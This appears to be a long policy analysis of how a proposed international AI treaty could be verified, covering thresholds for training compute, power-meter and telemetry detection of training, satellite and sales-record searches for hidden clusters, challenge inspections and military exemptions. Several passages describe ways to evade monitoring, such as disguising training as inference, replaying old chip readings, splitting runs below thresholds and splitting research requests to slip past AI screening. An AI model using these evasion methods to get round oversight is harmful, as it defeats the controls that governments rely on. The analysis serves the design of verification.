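The pause order may come too late because the translation run takes about 14 hours on all 10,000 chips, and testing a checkpoint for dangerous abilities could easily take longer. The same run would take nearly six days on 1,000 chips. Article VII allows the Body to limit how fast chips operate, so the Body could slow approved runs enough to supervise them.

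The rule for unanswered requests changed between the two versions of the treaty. In the version published by If Anyone Builds It, a training run could go ahead if the agency had not replied within 30 days, although the agency could extend that period as often as it liked and states could appeal against excessive delays. The MIRI draft requires written approval and sets no deadline for it, so a run cannot start until the agency approves it. This is safer, but it gives each superpower a veto over medium-sized training runs everywhere. A Chinese or American inspector could hold up a French company's run to help a competitor at home, and Article IV provides no specific appeal.

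The Body can exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. Some exempt runs could exceed the Strict Threshold under supervision. To tell these runs from illegal ones, inspectors would have to check that the company is training the model it described.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A company that planned to break the rules would not report its training, so inspectors need ways to detect undeclared runs. Article VII provides for continuous checks on all chip use at declared clusters, with less intrusive methods for sensitive military and intelligence sites. Some of the tools for this already exist, and others are still research projects.

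Inspectors and cameras could be used now. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, and that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. At a data centre, inspectors and cameras could confirm that the chips stay in their racks and that nobody rewires them. They could not easily tell whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions, because a rack looks much the same in either case.

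Electricity use is more informative. When thousands of chips train a model together, they typically all compute at once and then exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Chips running a finished model work on separate requests, so they usually have no common rhythm. In 2024 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that classifying work by its power use would probably be difficult if a state were determined to cheat. Two studies from autumn 2026 are more encouraging.

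In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, then trained a program to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. An improved version of the program caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, without having been trained on the disguise in question.

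The fourth disguise is to adjust only a small part of the model and mix these adjustments with ordinary inference. The improved detector caught it between 48% and 88% of the time. The rate rose to at least 98% after Gargiulo and Kulp added a check for the brief dip in power when the model's weights change. An evader who knew about the check might find a way around it. Their method also needs a probe on each chip, and they tested it on only one chip.

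*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a single meter for a whole facility, which would be much easier to install. The meter has to read power at least twice a second. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected it in at least 96% of five-minute periods, with false alarms in 1% of periods without a large training run. At that rate an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, so the method also combines readings from many periods before anyone is accused.

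They then simulated eight ways to hide training. The only one that worked well was varying the amount of work between exchanges so much that the rhythm largely disappeared. Its most effective form hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but combining the readings over a full day still detected 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a test on a very small model, the disguise also required 93% more computing to reach the same result. If that held at full scale, a forbidden run on the example cluster would take about 54 hours instead of 28, giving inspectors more time to detect it.

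These results make power meters a promising alarm, though nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre. The 13% of runs that escaped detection had particular rhythms, and an operator who knew which ones worked could choose them deliberately. Some permitted work, such as processing a large batch of documents with a finished model, has a similar rhythm and might set off the alarm. In Kimpson and colleagues' main simulations, the hidden run used 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and a run on a tenth of the chips would probably be harder to detect. On the example cluster, such a run would still pass 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, though meters on each row of racks might catch it.

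Chips also have sensors that can be read with no added overhead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used them to identify training with an average accuracy of about 98%, but accuracy fell to about 43% when the training was disguised in the way hardest to detect. The readings pass through software the operator controls, so, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, an operator could replay old readings from a legal job while the chips did something else.

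Inspectors could also monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that computes hashes of all the data passing through it. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes. Inspectors would keep only the hashes. Later they could pick some at random and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check that the data matched both the hashes and the declared work.

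The device would protect customers' privacy because inspectors would never read the messages. It would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out of the building, though it would not directly prevent the training run. Someone would still have to stop people from carrying the model out on a disk. Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

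### Keeping accounts of chip time

An operator could try to show that it had done no forbidden training run by logging every job. Inspectors would then check that the chip time left unaccounted for was too little for such a run. The example cluster has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 of them, or 1.3%, so the operator would have to account for about 98.7% of its chip time. A cluster ten times larger would be easier to find, but its operator would have to account for 99.87%.

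Inspectors could test the log by rerunning a random sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results, much as Shavit proposed in 2023 for training records. If false entries covered 1.3% of the chip time, and a rerun always exposed a false entry, about 230 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding one.

Finding somewhere to do the reruns is harder. The operator would have to hand over code and data that may be worth billions of dollars, so both sides would need a data centre they trusted not to leak. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". *Article VII* from If Anyone Builds It would use the international agency's own facility, while the MIRI draft says only that the Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the reruns. Repeating an AI computation can also give slightly different results, so inspectors would have to allow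 for small differences, and Cankaya and colleagues warn that a cheat could exploit this. Rerunning is therefore much less mature than cameras or power meters.

### Making forbidden runs physically difficult

Other tools would limit what the chips can do, so that inspectors would have less to detect. Chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data, while running a model for customers mostly involves sending text in and out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Links within a group would be fast, but those between groups would be too slow for training. Technicians could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

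Groups of 128 chips would be too large to enforce the MIRI draft's thresholds reliably. A single group could reach 10^22 FLOP in 22 hours and the ban at 10^24 FLOP in about 91 days without communicating with other groups. Groups of 16 would take two years to reach the ban, but some models might be too large to run efficiently on so few chips. Better methods for training over slow connections would further weaken the limit on communication between groups. The limit would be most useful against very large runs, since a group of 128 would need about 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

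Chips could eventually enforce the rules themselves. One proposal, called FlexHEG, would attach a secure processor to each AI chip to check the chip's work and control which other chips it can communicate with. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the broader FlexHEG framework was still at an early design stage in April 2026. Scher and colleagues think secure mechanisms of this general kind would take two to five years to develop, plus time to install.

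Less ambitious checks might come sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that could be in place within about a year for checking where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Exporters and accredited auditors would do much of the work. The paper suggests that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement, although a government hiding its own project would be harder to catch than a company evading export controls.

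When the Body can't establish what the chips are doing, the fallback under Article VII is to shut them down. This is the most dependable tool in the draft. Koopmanschap and Barten note that once chips are in a monitored building, someone can cut the power to all of them from a single point. But shutting down the example cluster would leave roughly $310 million of hardware idle, at 2025 prices.

The United States or China could also veto a shutdown order for a site on its own territory. The chips there would then keep running, though the other country would at least learn that its rival had refused to let anyone resolve the dispute.

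### A pause, a permit and a cap

The number of these tools a treaty needs depends on what it allows. A complete pause in the use of AI chips is the easiest rule to check. The chips alone in the example cluster draw about 7 MW at full power, so even a crude meter would show whether most of them were on. Governments could enforce this rule at declared sites with existing technology. But their citizens would lose every AI service that depended on those sites, so governments would probably accept a pause only in an emergency or for a short time.

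A pause on training alone would preserve services that run on inference, but inspectors would need to tell training from inference. They would not have to measure the size of a run, because any training would be a violation. The power meters of 2026 would be particularly useful for this kind of rule.

When training is allowed under supervision, inspectors know what to expect. The translation run should take 14 hours on 10,000 chips, so if the meter showed activity typical of training for 30 hours, they could ask the company to explain the extra 16. They would still need checkpoints or reruns to confirm that the company had used the approved hours to train the model it described.

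A cap on the size of training runs is the hardest of these rules to check. Some training is still allowed, so detecting its characteristic pattern of activity is no longer evidence of a violation. Inspectors would have to add up the computation that went into each model, possibly across several sites. An operator could train a model for 16 minutes, save it, and continue later under a new name. A hundred such runs, each just below 10^22 FLOP, would add up to almost 10^24. A treaty would have to specify whether successive runs on the same model count together, which the MIRI draft's definitions don't do.

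The draft combines all of these approaches except a general shutdown. Training below 10^22 FLOP needs no permission. This exemption makes sense for a small laboratory with a few chips, but a site with 10,000 chips would reach the limit in only 17 minutes, and an operator who was cheating could use the exemption to explain any suspicious signal. Negotiators could require operators to report training runs of any size at declared sites. This would create more paperwork for honest companies, but inspectors could then treat any unreported training as a violation.

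### When running a model is also research

Nearly all of these checks are designed to detect training. Scher and colleagues allow existing models to keep running because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much by themselves. They write that if models became able to automate a substantial part of AI research, an agreement would also have to control inference, which would require more intrusive measures.

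AI companies' own reports suggest that the assumption is already weaker. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

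These claims need some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and both companies benefit from making their products look capable. Writing code is also only part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), AI agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. People still choose the research priorities at OpenAI. But even a model that doesn't replace researchers makes a limit measured in FLOP loosen faster if it helps them find better training methods sooner. I therefore don't think negotiators could safely rely on the 2025 assumption today.

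The MIRI draft forbids research into more efficient training, whoever does it, but checks compliance mainly by monitoring people. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A data centre running many copies of a capable model could do some of this research with far fewer people to interview, and its power use would look like permitted inference.

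*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that if declared chips run a model capable of forbidden research, inspectors must also make sure nobody uses it for that purpose. One way is to have another AI system screen the requests, as many companies already do to catch people seeking help with biological weapons. But users can disguise a request, for example by splitting a research problem into harmless-looking pieces. A government that operated both the model and the screening system could also turn the screening off, unless inspectors controlled it.

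Physical measurements offer little help in identifying what inference is used for, because a chip may well use power in much the same way whether the model it runs is designing a training method or planning a holiday. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates power and cost monitoring of inference as "speculative" and finds no research or commercial product that uses it for governance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may become unreliable as models gain more ability from extra computation while they run. Reinforcement learning already blurs that distinction, because a model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the developer then adjusts the model based on the results.

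Negotiators could instead restrict which models declared sites may run. Older models with little research ability could run freely, while more capable ones could run only at sites with close supervision and strong security to keep their weights from leaving. This would do little about capable models that developers had already published, because anyone with enough chips could run a copy elsewhere. For unpublished models, Article VII might already provide the legal basis, since its checks cover all prohibited activities and it requires operators to switch off any hardware whose use the Body can't verify. The Body would have to test each model's research ability before approving the model, and again whenever someone found a better way to use it.

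## How undeclared clusters would be found and inspected

A government could let inspectors monitor every chip it declared and still train a forbidden model on chips it left undeclared. Companies might also hide chips from their own government. In Appendix D of the MIRI draft, which plans the search for AI chips, Scher and colleagues treat these as separate problems because the searchers have very different powers. A government looking for a company's secret cluster can demand sales records, search buildings and have police officers pose as chip dealers. A foreign government that suspects another state of hiding chips can do little of this and has to rely on what it can observe from outside, what people tell it, and whatever visits the agreement allows.

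Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as clusters get smaller, the search for undeclared ones will fail before the other parts of an agreement do. Inspectors who monitor declared chips know where to look, however small the clusters are, but a smaller hidden site gives off fewer signs and is harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. The eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare nevertheless focus more on controlling declared sites than on finding undeclared ones.

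If governments could track every new chip from the factory, they would have to do this search only once, for chips made before the agreement began. That would still be a large job, because more than 20 million H100-equivalents have already been sold.

### Satellite images

The best public evidence on finding data centres from above is Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how its analysts locate and measure the sites they track. They look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories. In one case, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the area for freshly cleared land. They then recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana.

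The analysts can also estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At sites where they had another estimate, their model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. The results can be very inaccurate when the analysts misidentify the equipment, as they did at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where the model gave an unrealistic 1.5 GW. Amazon's standard data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of chips, have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the model does not cover them.

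In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. A few months earlier, Koopmanschap and Barten had used a figure of 15%. The missing capacity may not be hard to find, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024.

However, few of the owners were trying to hide their clusters. Epoch AI's leads come from company announcements, news reports, social media and earlier research, and it often confirms them with building permits. Most of the sites are in the United States, where many local governments publish permits online. A government with a secret cluster would publish nothing, so the 45% measures how much a small research group can find from open sources and is only weak evidence of how easily deliberately hidden clusters could be found.

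Epoch AI also expects to miss many sites below 100 MW. H100 sites need about 1 MW per 1,000 chips, so 100 MW powers roughly 100,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues think sites above this size are hard to hide, and Epoch AI's work supports this. Scher and colleagues also think intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but there is much less public evidence for that.

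Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar figure by looking at buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat, enough to need cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, but the chips and their equipment fit in about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the site can use the same air-cooled machines as a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

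Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to establish a detection limit, since a program that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure is based on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

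Infrared images can add evidence that a data centre is operating, because chips that run constantly keep a building at a fairly steady temperature all day. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellite images are unlikely to show whether those are AI chips. Finding that out would usually take a visit or another source.

### Electricity use

A large AI site needs a substation and heavy transmission lines, which are visible even in publicly available satellite images. Scher and colleagues point out that a state could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and also visible. They suggest sending inspectors to every site with unusually high power use, including aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre.

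Electricity records are of limited help in finding undeclared clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Many other businesses also use a steady supply day and night, including 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States with an average capacity of about 75 MW. Smaller clusters are harder to distinguish. In these records, a 1 MW cluster resembles a large hotel or a cold store, and a 0.1 MW cluster resembles millions of ordinary commercial customers.

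Power records belong to electricity companies, which may answer to the government under suspicion. A site that generates its own power does not appear in them. Power data is most useful alongside satellite images. A building that looks ordinary but uses 10 MW deserves a closer look, as does a small building with a large cooling plant and no obvious reason for it.

More efficient chips will weaken both methods. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site held 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026, with 237 MW of power for its computing equipment. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by late 2028. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 12 MW at the 2026 ratio but only 4.4 MW at the projected one, well below the size at which Clymer's program worked. The treaty's limits are set in computing speed, while satellites and electricity meters measure heat and power,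 so a cluster with the same computing speed would gradually become harder to find. The MIRI draft would ban research into more efficient AI chips partly for this reason.

### Production and sales records

Governments can look for undeclared clusters by tracing missing chips rather than searching for buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours this approach, partly because many small data centres may soon be able to work together as one. A search for large buildings would miss such a network, but the factory that made its chips would still have records of them.

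Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, server manufacturers and distributors, then comparing them with owners' declarations. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the records instead of reading them all. Even a classified government project probably bought its chips at some point through a supplier that kept records.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China with no named owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

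The largest hidden cluster would probably be much smaller than a million H100s, because that many in one place would need about 1 GW, roughly as much as the largest known site. The same chips divided among a hundred sites would be far harder to find. Sales records limit how many chips a state could hide in total, and satellite images limit how many it could hide in one place.

Smuggling makes sales records less reliable. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a chip diverted to China on its way to another country is still recorded as a sale to that country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total.

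Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells, which gave about 700,000.

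The weakest part of the estimate is the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI's median guess is about 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators detected only 10%, the real total would be ten times what they had found, but if they detected 80%, it would be only a quarter higher than what they had found. Epoch AI's report gives the top of the range as 80% in one place and 60% in another.

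Other estimates are no more precise. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number at about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. As one check, CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

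Ranges this wide would not expose a false declaration. If China declared 300,000 smuggled chips when it had 1.3 million, the declaration would still fall within Epoch AI's interval. Inspectors could use the estimates to decide what to ask, but they would need records of particular shipments to show that a declaration was false.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how such a comparison might work. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, while NVIDIA had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, a difference of about 50,000. Nobody has shown that the unaccounted-for chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. Under a treaty, inspectors could ask the company where they were.

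Records can sometimes reveal very small purchases too. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined about six months of Chinese procurement contracts. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. Together in one building, these chips would make a cluster more than three times the MIRI draft's limit. They were often part of larger orders for many products, which made them harder for American regulators to notice. Buyers who left no public contract would have been even harder to find.

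### Insiders and intelligence

People can reveal clusters that are too small for satellites to detect. A data centre needs technicians, electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers, any of whom might notice that the site was missing from the official list. Baker and colleagues note that suppliers' documents could expose a hidden site, because data centres use many specialised components besides chips. They think whistleblower programmes could work even if a state spread its AI development over fairly small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic, since a smaller site has fewer employees and a lower public profile.

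Both views can be right, because the risk of exposure depends on how many people know about the whole project. Suppose each insider had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 10 insiders would have about a 10% chance of exposure that year, one with 100 would have a 63% chance, and one with 500 would almost certainly be exposed. A single small cluster might need only a handful of people, but a large network of clusters would need many more. The 1% figure is illustrative. Nobody knows the real figure, and it would probably be much lower in a country that punished informants' families.

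Article X of the MIRI draft is meant to raise that figure. It protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report violations in good faith, as well as their families and close associates. Governments may not dismiss, prosecute, imprison or otherwise punish them, and confidentiality agreements that would stop them reporting are void. The Coalition Technical Body would run confidential reporting channels, with an anonymous option. Other members would offer asylum and help whistleblowers leave safely.

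The asylum provision has precedents. In 1992, for instance, the United States set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. Asylum is the most important of these protections when the government is the violator, because such a government would have little reason to obey a rule against retaliation. The draft makes mistreating a whistleblower itself a violation, but it does not provide for rewards. Scher and colleagues think rewards might encourage more reports but could look like paying people to betray their country.

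Governments would also contribute what their intelligence services learned. The IAEA has benefited from such intelligence, such as satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared enrichment of uranium. The MIRI draft forbids members from interfering with each other's satellites and other national technical means, or deliberately concealing activity from them. Hiding a data centre's cooling plant from satellites would therefore be a violation even if nobody could establish how many chips it cooled.

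### How detectability changes with size

The table compares two assessments. Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be to foreign verifiers, while Koopmanschap and Barten judge whether anyone could find the site. The power figures assume H100s.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside | Methods that Scher and colleagues rate very useful | Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment |
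|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant and substation | Satellites, power use, sales records, whistleblowers | Detectable; difficult but not impossible to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | The same, plus monitoring of black markets | Mostly detectable; a state might conceal it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Similar to a hospital or hotel | Sales records, black markets, whistleblowers | Much harder to detect |
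| 100 | 0.1 MW | Similar to a container with air conditioning | Sales records, black markets, whistleblowers | No distinctive outside sign |
| Just over 16 | About 16 kW | A few servers in a room | Sales records, black markets, whistleblowers | Smaller than the sizes they analysed |

The two papers agree that satellites and power use stop being reliable ways to find clusters as size falls, somewhere between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft's limit is far below that, so at most of the sizes it covers, foreign governments would depend on records and people. Scher and colleagues give no measurements to support their ratings of these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten say they have not investigated active concealment closely, and they do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's searches. An honest government could probably find most of the medium-sized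 clusters on its territory, but the evidence that it could convince a rival of this is much weaker.

### Challenge inspections

Inspectors would have to enter a suspicious building to confirm what it contained. Under Article X, any party could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, whether or not it was on the register. The INF Treaty gave inspectors no such right.

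A request for an inspection would have to rest on credible information. The Executive Council could approve it, ask for more evidence or do nothing. After approval, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials from another member could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. Both the inspected country and the requesting country would have to accept the inspectors, and the Coalition Technical Body would help keep lists of suitable people. The inspectors could share only information relevant to the agreement.

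A day's notice should be short enough for inspecting a large site, because nobody could get thousands of chips past searches at the gate. A few servers would be easier to move out before the searches began. Operators could also erase data, but the undeclared cluster would still be a violation.

The larger delay would come before the 24 hours began. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision. If the accusing country first used the draft's separate dispute procedure, the accused country would have five days to explain itself. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete four training runs at the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in those five days.

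The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory. That would be enough to follow up good leads, but far too few to search for clusters without them. Suppose a screening program examined a million commercial buildings and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand. Inspectors would have to rule out about 1,000 wrongly flagged buildings, which would take 50 years. If other evidence reduced the list to 100 buildings and one of them held an undeclared cluster, 20 random inspections would have a 20% chance of finding it within a year. The Council could raise the limit, but only by consensus.

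### The veto over inspections

The main weakness of these inspections is that the United States and China must both agree to each one. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory or a friendly country's. It could also repeatedly object to the proposed inspectors without formally refusing the visit.

Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives each member the right to request an inspection of any facility or location in another member's territory to settle doubts about compliance. The MIRI draft keeps the right to request an inspection, but a Council member under suspicion must consent before it can be inspected.

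Negotiators could reverse the default, so that an inspection would go ahead unless most of the Council voted to stop it. The suspected country would have no vote. This would work badly in a Council of only the United States and China, because the United States alone would decide on inspections in China and could send inspectors to 20 Chinese military sites a year on thin evidence. The rule would need a larger Council with some members that both countries trusted to be fair, but adding members under the current rules would only create more vetoes.

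A veto would at least give the other side some evidence of a secret cluster, and that evidence would be stronger if innocent countries rarely refused inspections. Suppose American analysts thought there was a 10% chance that a Chinese site held a secret cluster, and that a guilty government would refuse an inspection 95% of the time. If innocent governments refused 30% of the time to protect other secrets, a refusal would raise the analysts' estimate to only 26%. If innocent governments refused just 5% of the time, it would rise to 68%. The two countries could make refusals more informative by routinely accepting inspections when they had nothing to hide.

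The draft partly offsets the veto by having the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, using their own intelligence services. The Coalition Technical Body would have to give both countries everything it received or produced. If China blocked an inspection, American analysts could still compare satellite images, sales records, informants' reports and the Chinese register.

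Outside evidence would work best for the largest sites, where it might be convincing without a visit. It would be much less useful for a suspected cluster of 1,000 chips, because the building would look ordinary and only an inspection could confirm or rule out the cluster. Without one, analysts might have to choose between ignoring a real violation and acting on weak evidence. A mistake could be serious, since the draft allows members to respond to credible evidence of a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, military force.

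Other members would be in a weaker position. The draft guarantees the Body's full information only to the United States and China, and few other countries have comparable intelligence services. If India suspected an American site and the United States vetoed the inspection, India would have to rely on its own sources or on whatever China chose to share.

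## Military and intelligence clusters

An AI treaty that exempted military clusters would bind only civilians, and a government could train a forbidden model on an army base. Covering military clusters would require armed forces and intelligence agencies to open their most secret computers to their main rivals. This problem is especially difficult under the MIRI draft, which requires the Coalition Technical Body to share its full register with both the United States and China, so China would receive the entry for an American code-breaking centre.

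### Exemptions in earlier agreements

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members from making nuclear weapons, but they may use nuclear material for other military purposes, such as powering submarines. Inspectors could hardly follow the fuel on board without learning about the submarine. Paragraph 14 of the standard IAEA safeguards agreement therefore lets a state withdraw such material from inspection while the military is using it. The state must tell the agency the amount and composition of the material, and may not make weapons from it (Mayhew 2023, *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*). Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

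The IAEA has little power to refuse such an arrangement. Its director general proposed that the agency's board approve each one, but the negotiating states objected that nobody should be able to block a use the treaty allowed. The final text requires the agency to agree as promptly as possible and limits the arrangement to matters such as timing and reporting.

Carlson (2021) points out that although the ban on weapons covers all of a state's nuclear material, the IAEA can't verify that fuel outside safeguards has not gone into a bomb. No state had used paragraph 14 by 2023, so nobody knows how well it would work. The first case may be Australia, which the United States and Britain plan to supply with nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS pact. Panellists whose remarks appear in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/1293* objected that the plan would move weapon-grade uranium to a non-nuclear state outside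 safeguards, and warned that this could damage the credibility of the whole system.

A similar rule for AI chips would be riskier. To make a bomb from submarine fuel, a state would have to remove the fuel from the reactor and process it, but it could start training a banned model on unmodified chips as soon as the inspectors left.

The United States has a broader exemption in its Additional Protocol, the agreement that lets the IAEA inspect some of its civilian nuclear sites. The agreement is nearly identical to the model for non-nuclear states except for a national security exclusion, according to *Additional Protocol*, a guide from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. If a current or former Defense or Energy Department site is "of direct national security significance", *Title 22* of the U.S. Code bars the government from declaring it and the IAEA from inspecting it.

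The US Department of Defense interprets the exclusion broadly in its instructions to staff (DoD, 2019). The exclusion covers sites the department leases as well as those it owns, and neighbouring facilities if a visit to them could give inspectors access to a military site. If officials don't have enough information to decide about a facility, they must exclude it until they do. They can also withdraw a site that the IAEA is already inspecting, for a set period or indefinitely.

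These rules would work badly for data centres. Suppose the Pentagon rented one hall containing 1,000 of the 100,000 chips on a commercial campus. The government could keep inspectors out of the hall, and also away from the other 99,000 chips if visiting those might reveal something about the hall.

The exclusion does limited damage to nuclear inspections because the United States is legally allowed to have nuclear weapons, so an excluded site can't hide illegal possession. A limit on AI training would also apply to the United States, which could use an excluded site to hide training that exceeds the limit.

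Europe's two main legal texts on AI also leave out defence. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence and does not oblige members to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Neither text sets up an international register of clusters, so the exclusions matter less than they would in a registry. The AI Act's test would be hard to apply to hardware because it depends on purpose, so inspectors would have to find out what a cluster was doing before they could tell whether they were allowed to inspect it.

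### Managed access to chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections of military sites and protects their secrets through managed access, which lets the host hide things unrelated to the treaty but still requires it to answer the inspectors' question. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows the host to remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings or rooms of their choice, and in exceptional cases admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

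In return, the host must allow as much access as it can. It must also make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

Inspectors could count AI chips under rules like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because they could still see how many servers there were if the host turned off the screens and covered the rack labels. They could not find out what the chips were computing if the host could log off every system. The convention allows hosts to do this because its inspectors are not there to examine computers, so an AI treaty would need a different rule.

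The rules on chemical samples are a more useful precedent. The host can insist that tests show only whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so inspectors don't learn what else the site makes. Similarly, a power meter at a military data centre could report only whether it had detected training. The full power record could be sensitive, since a rival might see an intelligence agency's computers become busier just before an operation.

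Some of the chemical inspection rules would be too loose for AI chips. The host has up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them into the site, whereas the MIRI draft allows 24 hours from the Executive Council's decision. Inspectors also may not search departing staff or their private cars, which matters little at a chemical plant, but someone could drive away with several AI chips. The MIRI draft allows officials to inspect any person or vehicle leaving the site.

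Nobody has much experience with managed access in a real dispute between governments. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) described a request for a challenge inspection as "uncharted territory", more than 20 years after the convention took effect.

### Lighter monitoring in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft has no military exemption. Article V covers every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a state's jurisdiction, so secret clusters would have to be registered too. Scher and colleagues note that some military and intelligence data centres may exceed this limit even though they do no AI work. The draft counts every supercomputer as a covered cluster, which would include those used to simulate nuclear explosions.

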